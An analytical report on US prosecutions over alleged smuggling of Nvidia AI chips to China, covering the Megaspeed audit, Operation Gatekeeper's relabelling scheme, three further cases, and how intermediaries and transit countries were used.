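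Megaspeed's suppliers began to restrict business with it in 2025. Super Micro placed a compliance hold on the company around late February, according to Inquisitr's account of the December indictment. US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed in May, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), and Nvidia put the company on its do-not-ship list in June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to a Fortune report cited in Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

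The ban did not end the supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reported that Bloomberg had found $787 million of later imports, about 17 per cent of the $4.6 billion total. Some of the goods may already have been on their way when Nvidia acted. But Nvidia also sells much of its output to companies that build servers, and those companies and their distributors sell to the final customer, so a do-not-ship list works only if they all apply it too.

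### The 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not find

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". As of Grunewald's article in November 2026, Nvidia had not published the number of chips it found in those warehouses. Huang told senators in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it had.

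The 50,000 figure is the number of GPUs that entered Malaysia and Indonesia in Megaspeed's name, according to customs data, minus the number auditors saw at the sites they visited. The GPUs missing from the audit could have been in another warehouse or only just arrived. Megaspeed could also have sold them to someone else in the region, or someone could have sent them to China. The subtraction can't establish which explanation is correct. Even when a chip's location is known, its legal status may depend on who owns it.

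| What is known about a GPU | Is it a smuggled chip? |
|---|---|
| Customs data record its import, but auditors cannot find it | Unknown |
| It is in a Malaysian data centre, and a Chinese company rents it from an owner with no Chinese parent | No, and before November 2026 the arrangement was generally legal |
| It is in a Malaysian data centre, and the ultimate parent of the company that received it is headquartered in China | No, but the exporter needed a licence |
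| It is in China, and no licence covered the shipment | Diverted, and smuggled if the people who sent it knew the shipment was unlawful |

Only the last row describes chips that smugglers may have taken to China, and a chip belongs there only if there is evidence of where it went, not just that it is missing. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes how Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300s, a recent Blackwell product, from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte to a data centre in China linked to Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. A rack found in China is much stronger evidence of diversion than a gap in an audit, but it does not show who sent it or what they knew, and it provides little evidence about the other chips in Megaspeed's name.

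The Company-1 allegations show why even a complete count needs checking. If prosecutors are right, auditors in August 2025 saw a warehouse full of servers that did not work. Nvidia says it located nearly all of Megaspeed's chips. That is reassuring if its staff switched the machines on and read the serial numbers from the GPUs, but less so if they counted boxes. The method matters because Megaspeed reportedly refused to open some boxes.

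### What the December indictment adds

Until December 2026, public suspicion of Megaspeed rested largely on the missing GPUs and the company's unclear ownership. On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment with specific allegations about orders and destinations. They accuse Shao of financing the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinating the servers' shipment to China, and using his own companies to hide who the orders were for. According to the Justice Department, one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and one of the customers was a technology conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Published accounts of the indictment do not name the conglomerate.

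The Justice Department also directly accused Megaspeed, writing in a passage Shalev quoted that the company "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also facilitates the diversion of controlled technology to China. But prosecutors did not charge the company or anyone who worked there. Oreskovic noted that they also did not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

Inquisitr used AI tools to compile a detailed account of the messages in the indictment from the Justice Department's announcement and news reports. After Super Micro placed its hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Prosecutors say Liaw responded by having Sun order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. In a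 text, Liaw allegedly named Megaspeed as the real buyer.

If the messages are genuine and complete, they are important evidence of what Liaw knew. Unlike a salesman who believes a customer's false paperwork, Liaw would have known that his own company had refused to deal with the real buyer and that the order would carry another company's name. The messages are less useful as evidence of where the servers went, because an order for Megaspeed could have ended up in one of its Malaysian data centres. Prosecutors will need to show separately that the destination was China. Inquisitr's account also does not establish that the Japanese company took delivery of the 1,000 servers.

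Liaw's other messages are more friendly than incriminating. On about 1 April 2025 he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July, a month after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its do-not-ship list, he urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly because Super Micro was starting to accept orders for them. In October 2025 The New York Times examined whether Megaspeed was helping China get banned Nvidia chips, and Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of the article. Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. A jury could conclude from that exchange that the two men feared exposure, or that they were reacting as businessmen to bad publicity about a customer.

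The July message does not identify the customer for the 256 servers, so it would be a mistake to add them to Megaspeed's total. It would also be a mistake to treat Megaspeed as Company-1, which allegedly bought in its own name to conceal customers in China. In the transactions involving Shao, Megaspeed was allegedly one of the customers that other companies concealed.

Because of this second arrangement, the figure of 50,000 GPUs is neither a minimum nor a maximum for smuggling connected to Megaspeed. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia would not attribute a server to Megaspeed if a Japanese company had ordered it, or if one of Shao's companies had sent it straight to China, so such servers would be missing from both the 136,000 and the audit. Nvidia could therefore have found every chip Megaspeed imported, as it says, even if people working on Megaspeed's behalf diverted servers to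 China, as prosecutors allege.

Much of the December news coverage concerned Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the indictment neither names her nor accuses her of wrongdoing, though it refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match her description. The relationship may bear on how carefully Nvidia examined a large customer, but it is not evidence of where any server went.

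Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips, describes itself as a "legitimate and lawful business" and has said it is conducting an internal inquiry. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that in November 2026, before prosecutors unsealed the new charges, the company said it had cooperated with US inspections and took export control laws seriously. Megaspeed also said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance practices. A published census with serial numbers read from working machines could settle what happened to the 50,000. To answer the allegations about Shao, it would also have to cover servers that other companies had bought for Megaspeed.

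## Operation Gatekeeper: false buyers and false labels

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, three months before the Super Micro indictment. The alleged false buyer in this case was a small company near Houston, while the one in the Super Micro case was in Southeast Asia. Much of the disguising took place in warehouses around New York.

The investigation covers two linked schemes. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, bought GPUs from Lenovo under false pretences and smuggled them out of the country, and both have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue "Tom" Gong of running crews that disguised GPUs for export. They accuse Benlin Yuan of helping the intended recipient try to recover a shipment that agents had detained. Both men have pleaded not guilty. A Hong Kong logistics company connects the two schemes. It paid Hsu for GPUs and was allegedly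 also the customer for some of the GPUs that Gong's crews relabelled.

### Hsu's orders from Lenovo

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying controlled GPUs from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, some of it through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan.

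Lenovo sold Hsu the GPUs from North Carolina. A sale from there to Texas is domestic and needs no export licence, so Lenovo relied on what Hsu told it about the final user. Once he had the goods, he could arrange the export himself and misdescribe them on the shipping papers.

The Wire China traced two of the orders using the plea agreement and other court papers. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so this order contained as many as 480. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He travelled to North Carolina in November to inspect the goods and then declared them as "Computer Servers". A courier company took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

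The other order was larger. In January 2025 the Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hsu $1.5 million. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. On 24 February BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta. At eight chips per baseboard, that was 256 chips, though Covering Katy News reported 32. Hsu then began sending goods through the New York warehouses.

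Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, questioned whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully. The question is fair, because the buying company had been dormant for a decade before it agreed to buy $160 million worth of GPUs.

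### How much of the $160 million reached China

According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of GPUs. Later accounts often leave out the attempts. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote that the network "smuggled at least $160 million worth" out of the United States. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* says Hao Global sold that amount to Chinese businesses, although it also quotes the wording about attempts.

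The $160.8 million total is the value of the more than 7,000 GPUs that Hsu bought or tried to buy. It includes the baseboards that BIS stopped in Atlanta and, apparently, orders that he never fully paid for. Although described as "at least" $160 million, the total is therefore closer to a maximum for the value of what arrived, and the other figures in the case suggest that the real amount was far lower.

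| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | GPUs that Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy |
| At least $60 million | GPUs that Hao Global purchased, according to the complaints against Gong and Yuan |
| $53 million | Hao Global's payments for GPUs |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global from China |
| About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of the GPUs that reached China |
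| More than $50 million | Nvidia products and cash seized in the whole investigation |

The estimate that about $50 million worth reached China comes from Covering Katy News. The same article states that law enforcement stopped "the $160 million worth" Hsu tried to export, and the two claims cannot both be true. The $50 million estimate fits the other evidence better. Hao Global paid only $53 million, and Lenovo had little reason to hand over equipment worth three times that. Ganjei also said that law enforcement had kept about $100 million more from going overseas, which is roughly the rest of the $160 million.

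Published accounts of the plea agreement give the number of GPUs ordered but not the number that arrived. $50 million would buy roughly 2,200 GPUs at the average price of about $23,000. The accounts trace the journey to Hong Kong in detail only for the first order, of up to 480 GPUs.

### Stickers for a brand that did not exist

The evidence against Gong comes from *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn account by BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill. He alleges that the Hong Kong company and its associates obtained GPUs through buyers who claimed their customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. The goods went to warehouses in New York and New Jersey, where people the staff knew as "engineers" came to "test and inspect" them.

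Gong, a former IBM engineer, owned a Brooklyn company that provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired the "engineers" to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that agents could find no trace of. Gong gave instructions in an encrypted group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 he posted an address in Secaucus, New Jersey, and said there would be 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. Another member asked for measurements so that two labels would cover the barcode and the trademark. That evening someone reported "finished with all 60". If O'Neill is right, a few people disguised up to 480 GPUs in a day, as many as in Hsu's first order.

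The labels matched the false export papers. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and an accurate one for H200s bound for Hong Kong would show that they needed a licence. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company instead declared the goods as "adapters" that required no licence, left the classification number blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. The supposed American exporter had an address in a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of it. An inspector who opened a box would have found an unfamiliar brand and a label reading "Adapter Group".

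O'Neill has much better evidence that the shipments were disguised than that they were delivered. A bill of lading from March lists 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" and names the Hong Kong company as the recipient. Agents believe these were GPUs because the false description matched others in the investigation, but O'Neill does not report that anyone looked inside.

Prosecutors will also have to prove that Gong knew the goods were for illegal export. One of his workers told agents that Gong had never explained the purpose of the labels, though the worker suspected it "was not a good thing". A second group chat may be more damaging, because Gong was a member and its name describes a New York label-changing service for the Hong Kong company.

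### The $1 million payment

On 10 May 2025 a representative of the logistics company that leased the New Jersey warehouse told agents about pallets there awaiting "inspection". Two days later an undercover agent watched workers applying SANDKYAN labels, and on 13 May BIS removed the goods. In the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan (2025), Tyler Fox, another BIS special agent, alleges that the people waiting for the GPUs then thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One allegedly offered him $1 million to return them, asked him to write a fictitious invoice for the money, and insisted on an inspection first.

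Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, a data-centre services company in Virginia with a parent in Beijing. Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy on about 21 May, when a colleague added him to a group chat about recovering the goods, and that he then supplied six inspectors. A participant asked him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or reveal who had sent them, and Yuan replied, "Alright." On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes and checked the contents against a list, while agents watched. The $1 million then went to a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents detained them, this time openly.

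Yuan and his colleagues then allegedly discussed how to get the goods released. One plan was to present Asiacom Americas as the customer and create matching contracts and invoices. The group chat included a document describing a Colorado company in the proposed chain of sales as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", with a suggestion to build it a simple website. According to the same document, there was no way to explain 100 H200 cards in the shipment that belonged to someone else.

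The messages are less clear about Yuan's own intentions. His superior at the Beijing parent company posted that document. Yuan had earlier asked what connection the Hong Kong company had to the goods, and said their response should be "based on the facts". In a voice message on 7 June, he warned that manipulating the documents would be "quite obvious". Fox takes this to mean Yuan knew the papers would show that Asiacom Americas was not the customer. A defence lawyer could argue that Yuan was objecting to his superior's plan.

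The complaint also covers 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, stored at the Asiacom Americas office in Virginia. An employee there was secretly helping BIS. Someone at a Shenzhen company linked to Fortune Global asked the employee to replace the Nvidia labels. Yuan allegedly let him remove them but not attach false ones, which Yuan feared could cause problems. Agents tracked the goods to New Jersey, where the shipment was described as "Contactor controllers" bound for Germany. After the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan, and BIS detained the shipment on 6 June.

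Neither batch left the United States, and the government already had the larger one when Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy. He could still be convicted, because a conspiracy need not succeed to be a crime, but a conviction would not add to the number of GPUs known to have reached China.

### What agents seized

The headline summary of the Justice Department's announcement puts the seizures at more than $50 million "in advanced GPUs". The text below it describes the same seizures as "Nvidia technologies and cash", so the GPUs alone may have been worth less. The announcement does not break down the total, but the court papers account for much of it.

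The New Jersey goods were worth about $30.3 million. They included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 Super Micro servers. The 85 A100s add less than $1 million. The 32 baseboards stopped in Atlanta were worth about $6 million at the average price of Hsu's order. The payment to the undercover agent may account for another $1 million in cash. Together these come to about $38 million, which leaves at least $12 million in other goods or cash.

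Some of the seized goods were not Hsu's. Papers in the New Jersey warehouse pointed to a Massachusetts retailer and to an Australian company that had supposedly bought 100 H200s, so subtracting the $50 million seized from Hsu's $160 million would not show how much reached China.

### The pleas, the trial and the White House records

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and an offence involving false export information. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and up to five for the other offence. As a naturalised citizen, he could also lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop. He has agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence.

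No outlet appears to have reported Hsu's sentence, which was due on 18 February 2026. The Wire China published its account after that date and mentioned only the plea. A delay would not be unusual, because courts often sentence cooperating defendants only after they have testified. Hsu's lawyers declined to comment.

Lawyers for Gong and Yuan did not respond to The Wire China. The best-known dispute before their trial was over government policy. In its Houston announcement on 8 December 2025, the Justice Department said that exports of H100s and H200s to China were "strictly prohibited". The same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales there.

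In early June 2026 a federal judge in Houston ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House communications about the policy, and indicated that failing to do so would warrant dismissal (Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, 2026). This is almost certainly the case against Gong and Yuan, given the court, charges and timing. The Justice Department argued the communications were privileged. On 15 June the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, withdrew the demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

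Trump's decision did not make earlier shipments legal, and agents found no licences for the goods they detained. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still had to enforce "the laws as they existed". But the decision could make a jury less receptive to the argument that sending H200s to China gravely threatens national security.

No verdict appears to have followed. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes still described the relabelling as something that Houston prosecutors allege.

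## The California, Florida and Thailand cases

The other three cases on the list are in Los Angeles, Tampa and Atlanta. None has a known guilty plea or verdict, so nearly everything known about them comes from prosecutors. As in Texas, the defendants allegedly bought or tried to buy from American sellers while lying about the final customer or destination. The cases differ most in how far the chips got.

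### ALX Solutions: at least 21 shipments

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, allegedly exported restricted GPUs through ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, east of Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX was founded shortly after the government began requiring licences for the chips. That timing is suspicious, though demand for AI chips also took off everywhere in late 2022.

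Court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* list three known employees: Geng, who handled the finances, Yang, the secretary, and an unnamed chief executive. All three had "full decision-making authority and shipment coordination", but prosecutors announced charges only against Geng and Yang.

ALX bought its chips from Super Micro. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s between August 2023 and July 2024 and falsely declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. One 2023 invoice for $28,453,855 listed a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not verify that the goods had arrived and found no such company at the address.

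The invoice probably covered many more chips than the 200 H100s, or other equipment as well. If it covered only those 200, each would have cost about $142,000, while Hsu paid Lenovo roughly $22,500 per H100 in the Texas case. H100s were more expensive in 2023, and a complete server costs more than its chips, but neither explains a sixfold difference. The 200 is therefore best read as a minimum for ALX's H100 purchases. The Justice Department valued the illegal exports at "tens of millions of dollars" without giving the number of chips.

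Export and business records show that a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders ship goods for others and have little use for an H100 themselves, so the real customer had to be someone else. The companies named as recipients never paid ALX, which instead received its money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

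These records don't show that all 21 shipments contained restricted chips, or that any particular one reached China. EconoTimes reported that the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left, because shipments to the stated destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then need a licence. To convict Geng and Yang, prosecutors will have to prove that they knew the chips were going on to China.

The best evidence of that may be on their phones, which agents seized when they searched ALX's office in the week before the arrests. The phones allegedly held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. Without the messages, a defence lawyer could argue that Asian customers had simply asked ALX to deliver to their freight agents and had paid through affiliates, but would still have to explain the missing Singapore customer.

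The prosecutors' most detailed example is the December 2024 shipment, which ALX allegedly mislabelled. US customs checked it, and it contained H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s, according to the court documents. The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card, but it is powerful enough to need a licence for export to China. It is unclear whether customs released the goods. The Justice Department mentioned the seized phones but no seized chips, and it dated the illegal exports up to July 2025, seven months after that shipment.

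An Nvidia spokesperson told the BBC that the case showed smuggling was "a nonstarter", because even small exporters face close scrutiny and diverted products get no service or support. But if prosecutors are right, a company with three known employees exported restricted chips for almost three years, and its Chinese customers kept paying for hardware that Nvidia would not support.

Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day, according to the Justice Department and Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Both faced a charge of violating the Export Control Reform Act. A judge released Geng, a permanent resident, on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang, who had allegedly overstayed her visa. Their arraignment was due on 11 September.

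What happened next is unclear. This case could be the unidentified one in which, according to EconoTimes, a ruling excluded key evidence. If that evidence was the messages on the phones, the case against Geng and Yang would be much weaker.

### Janford Realtor: two exports completed and two stopped

Janford Realtor presented itself as a real estate business in Tampa. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney there, called it "a complete front" in FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, and asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. The company used a phony address in an office building at a busy Tampa junction. In May 2025 one of its owners tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty", perhaps to make its purchases look less odd.

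The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarises the indictment of four people:

| Defendant | Alleged role | Export control violations | Smuggling counts | Money laundering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, 34, US citizen in Tampa | Co-owner of Janford; bought the GPUs | 4 | 3 | 9 |
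| Brian Raymond, 46, US citizen in Huntsville, Alabama | Supplied GPUs | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cham "Tony" Li, 38, Chinese national in San Leandro, California | Co-owner of Janford; helped find customers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jing "Harry" Chen, 45, Chinese national in Tampa on a student visa | Helped find customers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four also face two conspiracy charges, one for export control violations and one for money laundering.

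According to the indictment, as reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), Ho, Chen and Li looked for customers in China and placed orders through Janford and a second, unnamed American company. Ho and others then allegedly bought the GPUs from several vendors, including Raymond.

According to the indictment, Raymond, one of the four defendants, is the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. His LinkedIn profile lists him as running a company called Bitworks. Hsu, in the Texas case, deceived his supplier, but prosecutors say Raymond was a supplier himself and knew the GPUs were for illegal export. If they are right, asking the seller to check its customer would not have helped, because the seller already knew about the plan to export them.

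Proving what Raymond knew may be the hardest part of the case against him, because a distributor in Alabama can sell GPUs to a company in Florida without an export licence. He had recently listed himself as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged conduct, that Raymond had been a consultant, and that it had withdrawn a job offer to him.

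Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* says Raymond led the operation. (Two of the four are actually Chinese nationals.) The charges point more towards Ho, who faces as many counts of violating export controls as there were alleged exports, presumably one for each. Raymond faces half as many.

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began in September 2023 and date the first export to no earlier than October 2024. By January 2025, the defendants had allegedly sent 400 A100 GPUs to China in two exports through Malaysia and Thailand, using fake contracts and false paperwork to hide the destination. The Justice Department states as fact in its summary that these GPUs went to China but does not explain how investigators know they arrived.

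Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth exports, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government has asked for forfeiture of the H200s. The Justice Department did not mention forfeiture of the supercomputers, so it is unclear whether agents seized them or the sale fell through. FOX 13 reported only that investigators had recovered some of the parts.

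The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Most of this money would have gone on buying GPUs. Tom's Hardware instead called the figure the total value of the transactions, and FOX 13 reported that the defendants "made nearly $4 million", which could be misread as profit.

Agents in the Texas investigation valued 85 A100s at about $663,000, or $7,800 each. At that price, Janford's 400 A100s would be worth about $3.1 million, which the wires would cover. The 50 H200s would add around $1.1 million if they cost the same as Hsu's H100s, and the chips in the ten supercomputers would add another $1.8 million if each machine held eight H100s. The GPUs in the four exports would therefore be worth roughly $6 million, about 50% more than the wires totaled. The Chinese customers had probably paid for the completed exports and only part of the blocked ones.

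The wire transfers also help explain the many laundering charges. Money laundering usually means disguising the proceeds of a crime, but US law also covers sending money into the country to promote a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A payment from China for smuggled GPUs can therefore qualify as laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison per count.

Agents arrested all four defendants on 19 November 2025, in three states. EconoTimes still described the case as allegations in December 2026, which suggests there had been no trial, but it could have missed a guilty plea by one of the four.

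### Zheng, Kelly and English: two orders that fell through

The Thailand case involves the most expensive order of the three, but no chips were delivered. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, 56, of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly, 49, of New York State, and Tommy Shad English, 53, of Atlanta, with conspiring to commit smuggling and violate export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* bases its account on the criminal complaints and information presented in court.

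The three men allegedly began working together in about May 2023, planning to order servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies and send them on from Thailand to China. The Justice Department calls the California seller, which asked awkward questions, "Company-1". Prosecutors in the Super Micro case used the same label for the buyer.

The company wanted information about English's business before it would sell. In June 2023 Kelly wrote in a group chat called "GPU Partnership" that the company needed details of customers and revenue. He pointed out that CDW, a large American technology reseller, had a good website and published earnings reports. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." The next month Zheng posted the price the chips could sell for in China. Prosecutors say this shows all three knew where the servers were going.

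In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, claiming to act for a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China or any other restricted country, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million of the price.

The deal ran into trouble that same month, when English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread ahead of a compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, that American companies could not freely sell to businesses headquartered there, and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the thread. BIS restated that rule on sales to Chinese-headquartered businesses in May 2026, but at least one hardware seller already understood it two years earlier.

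In early February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the user in Thailand. The Justice Department does not name the chipmaker, a California company, but the description fits Nvidia. The purchase was never completed, and it is unclear what happened to the $20 million.

English tried again in April 2024, in the name of a second Thai company. He asked the same seller for 500 servers with controlled chips and signed a certificate stating that the Thai company was the final user, but that deal also failed.

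So no server in either order left the United States for Thailand or China, and the Justice Department does not say that agents seized any. The first deal failed about two years before the arrests, after the seller and the chipmaker examined the customer. As in Yuan's Texas case, a conviction would not add to the number of GPUs known to have reached China.

The messages may make this the easiest of the three cases to prove. In March 2024, between the two orders, Kelly drafted a note telling potential partners that he had customers in China, that China was "a banned country for distribution", and that a partner could act as a "pass through" for them. Zheng replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He worried that the wording would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people much the same, Zheng answered that "no one can hold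 it as evidence" against them.

A defence lawyer could argue that the men were exaggerating to attract partners, since they never delivered a server. That argument would be difficult, at least for English, because somebody paid $20 million toward the first order.

Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and prosecutors asked a California court to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. Prosecutors were due to decide on formal charges by June, but it is unclear what they decided.

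### What the amounts measure

The dollar figures in these three cases measure different things, and the largest comes from the case in which nothing was delivered. News reports and officials often describe a smuggling case by its largest dollar figure.

| Case | Amount | What it measures | Chips that allegedly reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | $28.5 million | One invoice from Super Micro | Unknown number |
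| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Wire transfers from China | 400 A100s |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | About $170 million | The first of two failed orders | None |

The amounts in the three cases total about $200 million, but 84 per cent of that comes from an order that never shipped. Janford's amount is the smallest, but it is the only case in which prosecutors have publicly said how many chips reached China. ALX may have sent more over its 21 or more shipments, and the H100s it bought are much faster than A100s.

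## Intermediaries and transit countries

As far as is known, none of the Chinese customers in the five cases ordered openly from Super Micro or Lenovo. Intermediaries bought, stored and shipped the goods for them. Prosecutors and journalists use half a dozen overlapping terms for these intermediaries. The distinctions matter because a prosecutor has to prove what each person knew, and a broker and a freight forwarder may know very different things about the same server.

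### Six kinds of intermediary

| Role | What the intermediary has to know | False statement the scheme needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company: buys under a false business purpose | That its stated business is a cover | What the company does | Janford Realtor, allegedly a real estate business in name only |
| Straw purchaser: buys in its own name for someone else | That the seller would refuse the real customer | Who the order is for | Hao Global, which told Lenovo that a Shenzhen company's order was for an American user |
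| Pass-through buyer: takes delivery as the supposed final user, then forwards the goods | That the goods will not stay | That it will keep and use the servers | Company-1 in the Super Micro case, allegedly |
| Broker: brings buyers and sellers together | Usually who is at both ends | Often none in its own name, though it may help others with theirs | Willy Sun, who has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case |
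| Freight forwarder: arranges transport for others | Where to send the boxes next, but not always what is in them | The contents or destination on the shipping papers | The forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia that received ALX's shipments |
| Reseller inside China: sells to the final user | Who the user is, but not always how the chips arrived | None to the American seller, which never deals with it | Unigroup Guoxin, which won a contract to supply A100s to a state institute |

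The labels describe a company's role in a particular deal, so the same company can fit more than one. Hao Global was a straw purchaser in its dealings with Lenovo and, according to the US attorney in Houston, also a shell company. A straw purchaser and a pass-through buyer differ mainly in how long they must keep up the deception. Hsu needed Lenovo to believe him until he had the goods. Company-1 had supposedly bought servers to keep, so it needed something to show the auditors who came months later.

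Freight forwarders are the hardest intermediaries to judge because they usually fill in customs papers from what the client tells them. If a description is false, the client may be the only one who lied.

Resellers inside China are the furthest from American investigators and seldom appear in the prosecutions, so most of the evidence about them comes from Chinese documents. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. Unigroup Guoxin, for example, won a contract to supply four A100s to an institute under China's industry ministry, but was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when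 C4ADS checked in June 2026.

The contracts are good evidence of who bought the chips, but much weaker evidence of smuggling. Nvidia could sell A100s to China freely until October 2022, so a reseller offering four of them three years later may have had old stock. Chinese chip sellers use shell companies overseas, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single business could therefore be both the front company abroad and the reseller in China.

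### Why smugglers use third countries

The licence rules largely explain which countries smugglers used. Until November 2026, sales to local companies in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore generally needed no licence, so a smuggler who could present a believable user there did not have to deal with BIS at all.

A lawyer who advises firms in the region said in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* that Chinese companies could also get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. An exporter needs a licence to supply such a subsidiary but can easily miss this requirement if the subsidiary hides who owns it.

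Distance also helps smugglers. Once a server is in Kuala Lumpur, the seller has been paid and has no routine reason to see it again. American agents can't stop a truck or open a crate in Malaysia without local help.

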